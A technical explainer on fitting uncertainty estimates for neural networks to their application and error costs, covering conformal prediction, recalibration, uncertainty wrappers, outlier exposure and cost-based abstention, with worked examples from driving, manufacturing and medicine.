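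Some detectors, like prior networks, train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another approach trains the network to be uncertain on a large set of outside images. In their test, this improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as noisy images. For a car that has to keep driving in fog, that loss could outweigh the better detection.

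## Fitting the estimator to the application's data

An estimator that has to work beyond the training data needs information from another source. Engineers may be able to draw on labelled or unlabelled data from the application, an expert's list of conditions that cause errors, or some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Labelled cases from the application

The simplest use of labelled cases is to recalibrate each subgroup separately. The pedestrian classifier always outputs a confidence of 0.90, but only 60% of its night-time outputs are correct. The engineers can remove this overconfidence by collecting labelled images from the road, sorting them into day and night, and replacing the 0.90 with the share of correct outputs in each group. If the confidence varies between images, they can fit a separate temperature for each group.

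Small groups give unreliable shares. With 100 night images, the standard error of the 60% is about 5 points, and with 25 it is 10. One remedy is to pull each group towards the overall share $p_0$:

$$p_g = \frac{r_g + m\,p_0}{n_g + m},$$

where $r_g$ of the group's $n_g$ outputs are correct and $m$ sets how many cases the overall share is worth. If the network gets 4 of only 10 night images right, then $p_0 = 0.9$ and $m = 10$ give 0.65 instead of 0.40. If the network really is that bad at night, the pull makes the estimator overconfident where it matters most, so a dangerous group needs more labels.

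Conformal prediction can also work per group, with a separate $\hat q$ for each. Each group then needs its own cases, at least 999 for the cyclist's limit of 1 in 1,000.

Some evidence on how many labels are enough for ordinary recalibration comes from language-model agents, which work through a task in steps, such as searching for documents and then answering. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. The agent could take up to six steps. At each step it estimated the probability that its final answer would be right, which produced 954 estimates. It answered 66% of the questions correctly, and its estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125.

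The team then fitted two estimators to labelled runs. One used isotonic regression to map the agent's stated probabilities to observed success rates with a curve that never falls. The other predicted success from the step number alone. The team repeated the fitting on 400 random splits of the runs. With 25 labelled runs, both estimators had a lower calibration error than the agent's stated probabilities in about three quarters of the splits, and with 200 runs they almost always did.

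However, the labels did not improve on the agent's ranking, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two runs. The step number had an AUROC of only about 0.56.

Isotonic regression reduced the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the calibration errors late in a run, when a monitor most needs to intervene, almost unchanged. Before the correction, the agent was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. Correcting each step separately would target this problem, but only 15 of the 300 runs reached the six-step limit, which leaves little data for fitting the sixth step's correction.

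The groups also have to be known when the system makes its decision. In hindsight, run length separates good runs from bad ones very well, since 77% of the three-step runs succeeded and only 13% of those that reached the limit did. A live monitor can't use run length, because the total is only available once the run ends. Engineers who sort recorded cases can easily make the mistake of grouping them by information that wasn't available at the time of the decision.

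The experiment with 25 runs covers one model from 2024 on one task, and two thirds of the runs had exactly three steps. Other results from the same study suggest that reusing a correction for another model or task is risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, including those where Qwen had been underconfident. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, the stated confidence of a small Llama model ranked its runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. Recalibration gave every run nearly the same confidence, which was calibrated but useless for telling successful runs from failed ones.

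Better ranking requires new information or a change to the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a confidence estimate to features of the whole run instead of the last step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the agent's stated confidence on the outcomes of its actions. On TextWorld, a set of text-based games, this training raised the ranking score from 0.522 to 0.775 and lowered ECE from 0.586 to 0.100. The test had only 37 successes among 600 steps, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

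### Unlabelled inputs from the application

A car records thousands of images a day, but people have to label them. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, the unlabelled images are enough to correct the intervals. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives more weight to the kinds of past cases that are more common in the application.

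The weights come from a short calculation. Let $p_{\text{src}}$ be the distribution of inputs in the past cases, $p_{\text{app}}$ the distribution in the application, and $g(x,y)$ any quantity of interest, such as whether an interval misses the true value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{app}}[g] = \iint g\,p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{app}}(x)\,dy\,dx = \iint g\,p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{src}}(x)\,w(x)\,dy\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[w\,g], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{app}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)}.$$

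This holds only if $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in the past cases and the application, and the past cases include every kind of input that the application will receive.

Nobody can write down the density of a camera image, so engineers usually estimate the ratio. They train a second classifier to tell past inputs from application inputs. If it gives input $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the application, Bayes' rule gives

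$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{src}}}{n_{\text{app}}},$$

where $n_{\text{src}}$ and $n_{\text{app}}$ are the numbers of past and application inputs used to train it. With equal numbers, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

Suppose a network estimates the gap between a car and a cyclist, and the engineers have nine past cases with known errors. Six are from wide roads and three from narrow lanes. In the town where the car will drive, a third of such encounters happen on wide roads and two thirds in narrow lanes. Each case is weighted by its road type's share of encounters in the town divided by that type's share of the past cases, so a wide-road case gets a weight of $(1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5$ and a narrow-lane case gets $(2/3)/(1/3) = 2$.

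| Error of the estimate (m) | Road | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wide | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | Wide | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | Wide | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.12 | Narrow | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | Wide | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.20 | Wide | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | Narrow | 2 | 6.5 |
| 0.30 | Wide | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.45 | Narrow | 2 | 9.0 |

The method sets $\hat q$ to the first error at which the running total reaches $(1-\alpha)\bigl(\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}\bigr)$. The sum includes the new input's weight, $w_{\text{new}}$, because that input's error is unknown and could be larger than all the others. For a narrow lane and 80% coverage, the total must reach 0.8 × (9 + 2) = 8.8, so $\hat q$ is 0.45 metres. If the network estimates a gap of 1.9 metres, the interval runs from 1.45 to 2.35 metres. Split conformal prediction without weights would use the eighth error, 0.30 metres, and give an interval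 from 1.60 to 2.20 metres.

Coverage of 90% requires a total of 9.9. The nine cases add up to only 9, so the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining.

In general, the interval is finite only if $w_{\text{new}} \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_i w_i$. The average weight of a new input is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{app}}[w] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[w^2]$, which the past cases estimate as $\sum_i w_i^2 / n$. Since the weights of $n$ past cases add up to roughly $n$, an input of average weight gets a finite interval only if

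$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The quantity $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. In the example it is 81/13.5 = 6, while 90% coverage requires 9.

When few past cases resemble those in the application, collecting more data of the same kind helps slowly. If only 10 of 1,000 past cases come from narrow lanes, each of them gets a weight of about 67 and each wide-road case 0.34. The 1,000 weighted cases then carry about as much information as 22 unweighted ones. The method can still give a 90% interval for a narrow lane, but not a 95% one. Without any narrow-lane cases, reweighting cannot make the data represent narrow lanes.

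In Lawal and colleagues' comparison, weighting improved coverage under mild shift, but the method abstained on some cases. Weighting can't correct for a change in the relation between input and output, which occurred in their air-sensor data. If the inputs look the same as before, the weights stay near 1, and the method doesn't widen its intervals or abstain.

### An expert's list of conditions

People who know an application can often say when its network will struggle. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, explains why the network may not use such knowledge. For example, knowing that an image has low resolution helps to predict whether the network is wrong, but training tends to discard this information because it doesn't help the network recognise the object. Kläs attributes uncertainty to three sources: the limits of the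 model, the quality of the current input, and use outside the scope for which engineers built and tested the model.

Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE turned this division into the uncertainty wrapper, a separate component that treats the network as a closed box. Engineers build it in four steps:

1. They list the factors that make errors more likely, such as rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one. This is the quality model.
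2. They fit a decision tree that uses these factors to sort cases into groups (leaves) with similar error rates.
3. They count the network's errors in each leaf on fresh, representative data and compute an upper bound on the error rate.
4. They add a scope check, which estimates the chance that the system is outside its intended conditions, for example from its GPS position.

In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current conditions and returns its bound as the uncertainty.

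Suppose one leaf in the brake-disc plant contains discs photographed in normal light through a clean lens. The fresh data include 200 such discs, and the network misjudges 2 of them. A standard upper bound $u$ at 99.9% confidence is the error rate at which 2 errors or fewer would occur only once in 1,000 such samples:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{200}{i} u^i (1-u)^{200-i} = 0.001.$$

The solution is $u = 0.055$, a bound more than five times the observed error rate of 1%. With 20 errors in 2,000 discs, the observed rate would be the same but the bound would be 1.9%. Even a leaf with no errors in 200 discs has a bound of 3.4%. A tree with many small leaves describes conditions more precisely but has looser bounds.

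Suppose the scope check also estimates a 2% chance that the disc is of a type the network was not built for. If the engineers count every output for such a disc as wrong, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.945 × 0.98, or 7.4%.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on photographs of German traffic signs, taken in series as a car approached each sign. They added nine simulated defects, including rain, darkness and motion blur, in combinations based on real weather records and street locations. The network misread 7.9% of the images. Taking a majority vote over all the images of a sign up to that point reduced the error rate to 5.6%.

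The vote needs its own uncertainty estimate. The team compared several ways to compute it using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). A method that always gave the overall error rate as its estimate would score 0.0526.

| Uncertainty of the majority vote | Brier score (lower is better) | Part due to overconfidence |
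|---|---|---|
| Wrapper's value for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the values so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest value so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest value so far | 0.0588 | Almost 0 |
| New tree that also uses the history of the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the values was the most overconfident method because it wrongly treats errors in successive images as independent. The new tree also received features such as the share of earlier images that agreed with the vote. The tree assigned its lowest bound, 0.72%, to 66% of the cases.

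That bound is probably less certain than it looks. The calibration images came from only 392 series of real photographs, which the team altered in 28 ways each, so counting every image as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is. The team also left out the scope check and kept all test images within the intended scope, so the results don't show how the wrapper behaves outside it.

None of the methods in the table is a standard estimator for neural networks. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) cites an earlier comparison of wrappers with deep ensembles, in which Jöckel and Kläs found wrappers especially useful when conditions were not ideal, for example when training data were limited. The group that developed wrappers also made that comparison.

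The tree's uncertainty estimates can also jump at a split. If it splits at a distance of 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can get very different uncertainties. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements on simulated street scenes. Random forests were the most promising by Brier score, but to check a forest, an engineer has to read many trees instead of one.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to blood samples from 100 donors. A machine measured about 65,000 cells per sample, and small networks classified each cell as belonging to a given type or not. Here the wrapper's factors included the number of similar cells in the sample and whether the network had given them the same label.

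A doctor needs the share of each cell type more than the label of any one cell, so the team added up the uncertainties. If the network labels 300 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes with an uncertainty of 2% each, and the other 700 as something else with an uncertainty of 1% each, the lower limit for the lymphocyte count is 300 × 0.98 = 294 and the upper limit is 300 + 700 × 0.01 = 307.

For lymphocytes, giving the tree the network's predicted label as an input lowered the Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00286. For B and T cells, the more elaborate factors did not improve on the basic measurements. The comparison was again between versions of the wrapper. Doctors would use such a system to look for immune disorders, but all the donors were healthy and the team built no scope check.

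A wrapper also fails if the experts list the wrong conditions. Suppose the plant's list covers light, dirt and oil, but a worn casting mould causes most errors. In the leaf with the 5.5% bound, 5% of the discs come from the worn mould, and the network misjudges 10.5% of those, compared with 0.5% of the others. The leaf's overall error rate is 1%, well below the bound. If the worn mould later supplies 80% of the discs, the error rate rises to 8.5% and the bound no longer holds. The wrapper still reports 5.5% because none of its listed factors has changed.

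The correct answers can change as well. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. Old calibration data would contain none of the new signs, and a GPS check would not detect the change because the car would still be in Germany.

### Performance per situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also start from a list of conditions but combine them into situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. For each situation they keep a running count of successes and failures. The estimated success rate after $r$ successes in $n$ cases is

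$$\hat p = \frac{r+1}{n+2},$$

which starts at 0.5 and moves towards the observed rate as cases come in. They tested this on a detector that looks for people in 10,000 driving images. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
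| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The pooled figure of 0.653 doesn't show how much lower the result is in fog, at 0.25. That estimate rests on 22 people, so it has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Herd and colleagues recommend collecting more data in such a situation or not using the system there.

The expected recall for a whole application is the average recall across situations, weighted by how often each occurs. If clear days make up 90% of a car's encounters with people, rainy nights 9% and foggy dawns 1%, the average is 0.64. In a harbour town where the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, it is 0.52. The engineers can calculate this second figure without labelling any images from the town, provided that fog there affects the detector in the same way.

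It may be unclear which situation the system is in. If a weather classifier is 80% sure of fog, CUBICS counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in the alternative. A classifier that is often wrong distorts the estimates more. If 20 people photographed on clear days are mistakenly counted under fog, and the detector found 13 of them, the estimate for fog rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Herd and colleagues simulated such errors and found that they make the estimates for different situations more alike and most affect situations with few cases.

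Eight conditions with three values each already make 6,561 situations, most of which would have almost no data. Old and new cases also count equally, so the estimates react slowly if the detector's performance changes. Situations that nobody listed don't appear in the average.

On the real images, Herd and colleagues compared their estimates only with the pooled rate. They did not check whether the estimates predict recall on new images better than the detector's confidence scores do. CUBICS is useful for finding gaps in the evidence, but its value as an uncertainty estimator still needs to be tested.

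### Knowledge of what unfamiliar inputs look like

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), adds unfamiliar examples to the training of a classifier. On familiar inputs, the network learns the correct label as usual. On the outliers $\tilde x_j$, it learns to spread its probability evenly over all $K$ labels:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde x_j),$$

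where $\lambda$ sets how much the $m$ outliers count. With two labels, an outlier costs 0.69 if the network assigns 0.5 to each and 2.31 if it assigns 0.99 and 0.01. The brake-disc plant could use photographs taken through smeared lenses as outliers, and the line would then send similar images to the inspector.

The method trains the network on outliers that the engineers anticipated. Images taken through a smeared lens, for example, teach it little about discs from a new foundry. Li and colleagues' comparison with ordinary training also showed that better detection of new classes can come with lower accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions.

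A gentler way to use unlabelled examples is to state in advance what the network should output for them, and how firmly. Klarner, Rudner and colleagues did this for drug discovery in *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (2023). Chemists have test results for relatively few molecules, often closely related ones, but want predictions for very different molecules. The method therefore takes a set of context molecules from the wider range of drug-like chemistry and minimises

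$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_i \log p\bigl(y_i \mid f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q(f(X_c)) \,\|\, p(f(X_c))\bigr).$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution over functions $f$, $X_c$ is the set of context molecules and $p$ is the prior distribution, which the researchers choose. The first term rewards fitting the known results. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between $q$ and $p$ on the context molecules.

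Suppose the prior for an untested molecule is a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which means the molecule could be active or inactive. If the model predicts a score of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 4.8. Only evidence from the tested molecules can justify this penalty, so the model stays uncertain where it lacks such evidence.

Klarner and colleagues tested the method on antimalarial activity data, split so that the test molecules differed strongly from the training molecules. They report that it was more accurate and better calibrated than a broad range of existing methods, including pre-training on unlabelled molecules. The method depends on the choice of context molecules and on the prior. If a promising drug belongs to a chemical family that the context set lacks, the prior doesn't constrain the model for that family. A new laboratory procedure that changes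 which molecules count as active would make the old results and the predictions wrong.

A learned failure predictor is trained to recognise which inputs the network gets wrong, rather than which are unfamiliar. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for a person detector. They labelled each training photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Their predictor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model trained on unlabelled photographs. It maps each set of features to a short vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

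The system rejects an image if the angle is too large. The team set the cut-off to reject 5% of the safe images in a validation set, and kept it for all tests. They then measured what percentage of the people in the accepted images the detector found.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog | Sketches | Average over six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every image | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
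| Distance to the nearest training images | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM, another detector of unfamiliar features | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| Failure predictor using DINO features alone | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' predictor | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the predictor is far better than the standard methods for recognising out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which hardly improve on accepting everything. This is expected because the detector's misses there have little to do with unfamiliarity. Part of the advantage comes from the labels, since the standard methods were given only safe images. But the labels don't explain all of it, because the predictor that used DINO features alone had the same labels and reached only 69.1%.

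The advantage mostly disappears on unfamiliar images. The average of 34.2% is only slightly above the 32.8% of the simple distance method, which doesn't need examples of failures. Both standard methods do better on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new kinds of images as well, which its results contradict.

The predictor learned from failures on ordinary photographs, and a detector may miss people in sketches for other reasons. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained the predictor on the detector's own training photographs, on which a detector usually makes fewer mistakes than on new ones. Engineers who build such a predictor should collect the detector's failures on new images from their own application, and do so again whenever they retrain the detector.

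## Fitting the estimator to the costs of errors

Data from the application can make an estimator's probabilities more accurate, but the engineers still have to decide how certain the system must be before it acts without asking a human. That depends on the harm each error would cause and the burden of asking.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose every wrong label costs the same amount $c$ and a review costs $r$. If the most probable label has probability $q$, acting on it costs $c(1-q)$ on average, and abstaining costs $r$. The system should therefore act if

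$$q \ge 1 - \frac{r}{c}.$$

With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, the system acts when the probability $q$ of the most likely label is at least 0.95. With two labels, $q$ is never below 0.5, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, trace this kind of abstention to a rule that Chow published in 1970.

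Suppose that at the brake-disc plant, shipping a defective disc costs 50,000 euros, scrapping a good one costs 40 euros, and having an inspector review a disc costs 5 euros. Let $p$ be the probability that a disc is defective, and assume for now that the inspector makes no mistakes.

| Decision | Expected cost in euros | Cheapest if |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | $50{,}000\,p$ | $p < 0.0001$ |
| Review | $5$ | $0.0001 < p < 0.875$ |
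| Scrap | $40\,(1-p)$ | $p > 0.875$ |

Passing has a lower expected cost than a review if $50{,}000\,p < 5$, and scrapping does if $40(1-p) < 5$. With $C_{\text{ship}} = 50{,}000$, $C_{\text{scrap}} = 40$ and $C_{\text{rev}} = 5$, these conditions become $p < C_{\text{rev}}/C_{\text{ship}}$ for passing and $p > 1 - C_{\text{rev}}/C_{\text{scrap}}$ for scrapping.

Without an inspector, the line would have to pass or scrap each disc. The two options have the same expected cost at $p = 40/50{,}040$, or about 0.0008, so the line would scrap discs that are 99.9% likely to be good. At that threshold, the expected cost of either option is 39.97 euros, which is the most a review could cost and still be worthwhile.

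Inspectors sometimes miss defects. If they miss 0.9% of them, a review costs $5 + 450\,p$ euros on average. This barely changes the cut-off for passing a disc, but it lowers the cut-off for scrapping one from 0.875 to 0.071. Above 0.071, scrapping a disc costs less on average than reviewing it, because the inspector might ship a defective one.

### A tiny error in the probability can be expensive

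Suppose 2,000 of the day's 10,000 discs come from a new casting batch. The estimator gives each a 0.00005 probability of being defective, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000. At the estimated probability, passing a disc would cost 2.50 euros on average, half the price of a review, so the plant passes all 2,000. The actual average cost is 50 euros, so the plant loses 45 euros per disc compared with a review, or 90,000 euros a day.

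This would barely change an average calibration score. The gap between stated and true probability is 0.00095, which adds 0.00019 to the expected calibration error (ECE) because the batch makes up a fifth of production. Even the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the affected discs rises by only about 0.002. A disc rated 0.4 whose true probability is 0.6 has a gap more than 200 times as large, but that error has no consequence because the line sends the disc to the inspector in either case.

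The engineers should therefore check calibration near the cut-offs, which takes a lot of data here. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 passed discs is defective, they would need to check about 30,000 passed discs and find none defective, by the formula for error-free cases. Nobody at the plant can verify a stated probability of 0.00005 for a small batch.

### Building the costs in

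Loss-calibrated training puts the costs into the training objective, so that the network works hardest on the distinctions that change a decision. In Bayesian versions, which keep a distribution over the network's weights, training favours distributions that lead to cheap decisions. A simpler relative weights each defective disc in the training loss by $w$ and each good one by 1. A flexible enough network then learns to output

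$$p' = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + (1-p)}$$

instead of $p$. With $w = 50{,}000/40 = 1{,}250$, the point where passing and scrapping cost the same moves from 0.0008 to 0.5, and the cut-off for passing moves from 0.0001 to 0.11. The critical discs no longer crowd together just above zero, where ordinary training has little reason to tell them apart. But $p'$ isn't the probability of a defect, so anyone who reads it as one will be badly misled, and a change in prices calls for retraining or a conversion. The method also gives no bound on the cost of the resulting decisions.

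Conformal risk control does give one. It takes a finished estimator and adjusts only how cautiously the system uses it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any loss that has an upper limit $B$ and never rises as caution increases. Let a higher $\lambda$ mean more caution, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on recorded case $i$. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

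$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\Bigr] \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$.

If the engineers also knew the next case's loss, they could pick the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the average of all $n+1$ losses within $\alpha$. If the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss would also be within $\alpha$. Since they don't know its loss, they assume the worst value, $B$. This can only make their choice of $\lambda$ more cautious, and more caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss stays within $\alpha$.

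At the plant, the loss is 50,000 euros when the line passes a defective disc and zero otherwise. A limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes $\alpha = 5$ euros per disc. With 49,999 recorded discs, the bracket can total at most 250,000 euros. The worst-case term accounts for 50,000 of that, so the chosen cut-off may let through four of the recorded defective discs. The plant needs at least 9,999 records, as does any application whose largest possible loss is 10,000 times the limit. With fewer, the worst-case term alone exceeds the limit, and the line has to send every disc to the inspector.

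*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the bound holds on average over both the recorded data and the new case. A plant has only one set of records, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too lenient for as long as the plant uses it. In an experiment on outlining polyps in images of the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded the limit. Part of that spread comes from the finite number of test images.

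The plant's total cost, an obvious target, does not meet the requirement that more caution never raises the loss, because more caution reduces the number of shipped defects but adds reviews. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. They fix this by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that level of caution or any greater one. This fix is useless for total cost, because every good disc would count as a 5-euro review even when the line passes it.

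*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one, which applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each case's loss. The milder version leaves out the worst-case term, and its guarantee holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. A loss that never rises with caution makes the choice of $\lambda$ stable, and that stability gives the bound. Procedures that are stable for some other reason can therefore have a bound too. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts how a system chooses its actions, and the expected loss need not fall steadily there either.

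Learn then Test avoids the requirement altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a cut-off as a series of statistical tests:

1. List candidate cut-offs before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, assume that its true risk is above $\alpha$ and compute a p-value, which bounds the chance of recorded results this good under that assumption.
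3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough, with a correction for testing several at once.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every cut-off that survives has a true risk of at most $\alpha$. The engineers can then pick any of these, for example the one that saves the most reviews. If none survives, the method returns nothing.

The plant's criterion is that the line may pass at most 1% of defective discs. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 defective discs on record. If the true share were exactly 1%, the line would pass four or fewer of them with a probability of 2.9%, and five or fewer with a probability of 6.6%. With $\delta = 5\%$, a cut-off is therefore accepted if it passes at most four. Conformal risk control would allow nine with the same discs, since $(9+1)/1{,}001$ is still below 1%. The plant has to accept the stricter count to get a bound that holds for its own records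 with a stated probability.

With 100 candidates in no particular order, the simplest correction in the third step (dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates) would lower the limit from four passed discs to one. If the engineers test from the most cautious cut-off to the least cautious and stop at the first failure, they need no correction and can keep the limit of four.

| Method | What it adjusts | Bound | How the bound holds | What it needs |
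|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-calibrated training | The network's weights | None | – | Costs that are known before training |
| Conformal risk control | One level of caution | Expected loss at most $\alpha$ | On average over recorded data and new cases | Exchangeable cases; a loss with an upper limit that never rises with caution |
| Learn then Test | One or several cut-offs | Expected loss at most $\alpha$ | With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded data | Independent cases from one distribution; a loss with an upper limit, for exact p-values |

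Both guarantees lapse when operating conditions depart from those of the recorded data.

### What a cautious decision-maker needs

Calibrated probabilities are enough for the cost rule to minimise average cost. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that, if a forecast is calibrated, acting as though it were true gives at least as high an expected utility (benefit, or cost with the sign reversed) as any other way of turning forecasts into actions. The premises are demanding, because the whole list of label probabilities has to be calibrated at every value it takes, and the utilities have to express how bad each outcome really is.

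Kiyani and colleagues ask what changes for someone who wants protection from bad outcomes rather than a good average. For each input $x$, the decision-maker takes an action $a(x)$ and receives a promised level of utility $\nu(x)$. The promise has to hold with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\Pr\bigl[u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\bigr] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Within this constraint, the promised levels should be as high as possible on average. In finance, the corresponding quantity for a single decision is called value at risk.

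They prove that this decision-maker can do as well with a prediction set as with the full probabilities, provided the set suits the utilities. The best policy takes a set with coverage $1-\alpha$ and chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Their experiment with chest X-rays has four diagnoses and four actions. The example below uses the utilities for two of the diagnoses and an invented patient who is healthy with probability 0.8 and has COVID-19 with probability 0.2.

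| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Utility if COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Average for this patient | 8.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Worst case for this patient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who maximises the average sends the patient home. Someone who has to consider both diagnoses orders more tests.

On the real X-rays, the policy based on calibrated probabilities took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. Kiyani and colleagues reduced this share to under 10% with $\alpha = 0.02$, while lowering average utility by less than 5%. For film recommendations, their method avoided 75% of the worst errors but lowered average utility by 15%.

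The X-ray comparison is less decisive than it looks. With these utilities, taking no action has the highest average only if the network gives "healthy" a probability above one half. The network must therefore have rated most of the COVID-19 patients as probably healthy, and a better network would have narrowed the gap. The utilities also came from an AI-assisted process, and they place an untreated infection no more than 10 points below the ideal. A defender of expected cost could argue that these utilities are wrong. If an untreated infection counted as −20 instead of 0, the average for "no action" would fall to 4.0, and the expected-cost rule would also lead to more tests.

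Value at risk has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond $\alpha$ are. Suppose the brake-disc plant adopts it for each disc with $\alpha = 0.05$. A disc with a 4% chance of being defective then looks safe to pass, although passing it costs 2,000 euros on average. It would look just as safe if a defect cost 50 million euros instead of 50,000. The plant would have to set $\alpha$ near 0.0001, where it has very little data. Expected tail loss, the average over the worst outcomes, would account for their severity, but this theory doesn't cover it.

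The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Suppose a hospital's system recommends surgery for 50 of 1,000 patients and monitoring for the rest. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the promise may fail for 50 patients, and they could be exactly the 50 who have surgery. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the promise to hold separately for every action:

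$$\Pr\bigl[u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X) \mid a(X)=a\bigr] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } a.$$

This is harder than calibrating separately for day and night. Which patients have surgery depends on the prediction sets, so changing the sets also changes the group for which they have to be right. Zhu and colleagues jointly fit a separate threshold for each action. The resulting policy meets the guarantee for every action but may not be the best policy that does. The method works only for a finite list of actions.

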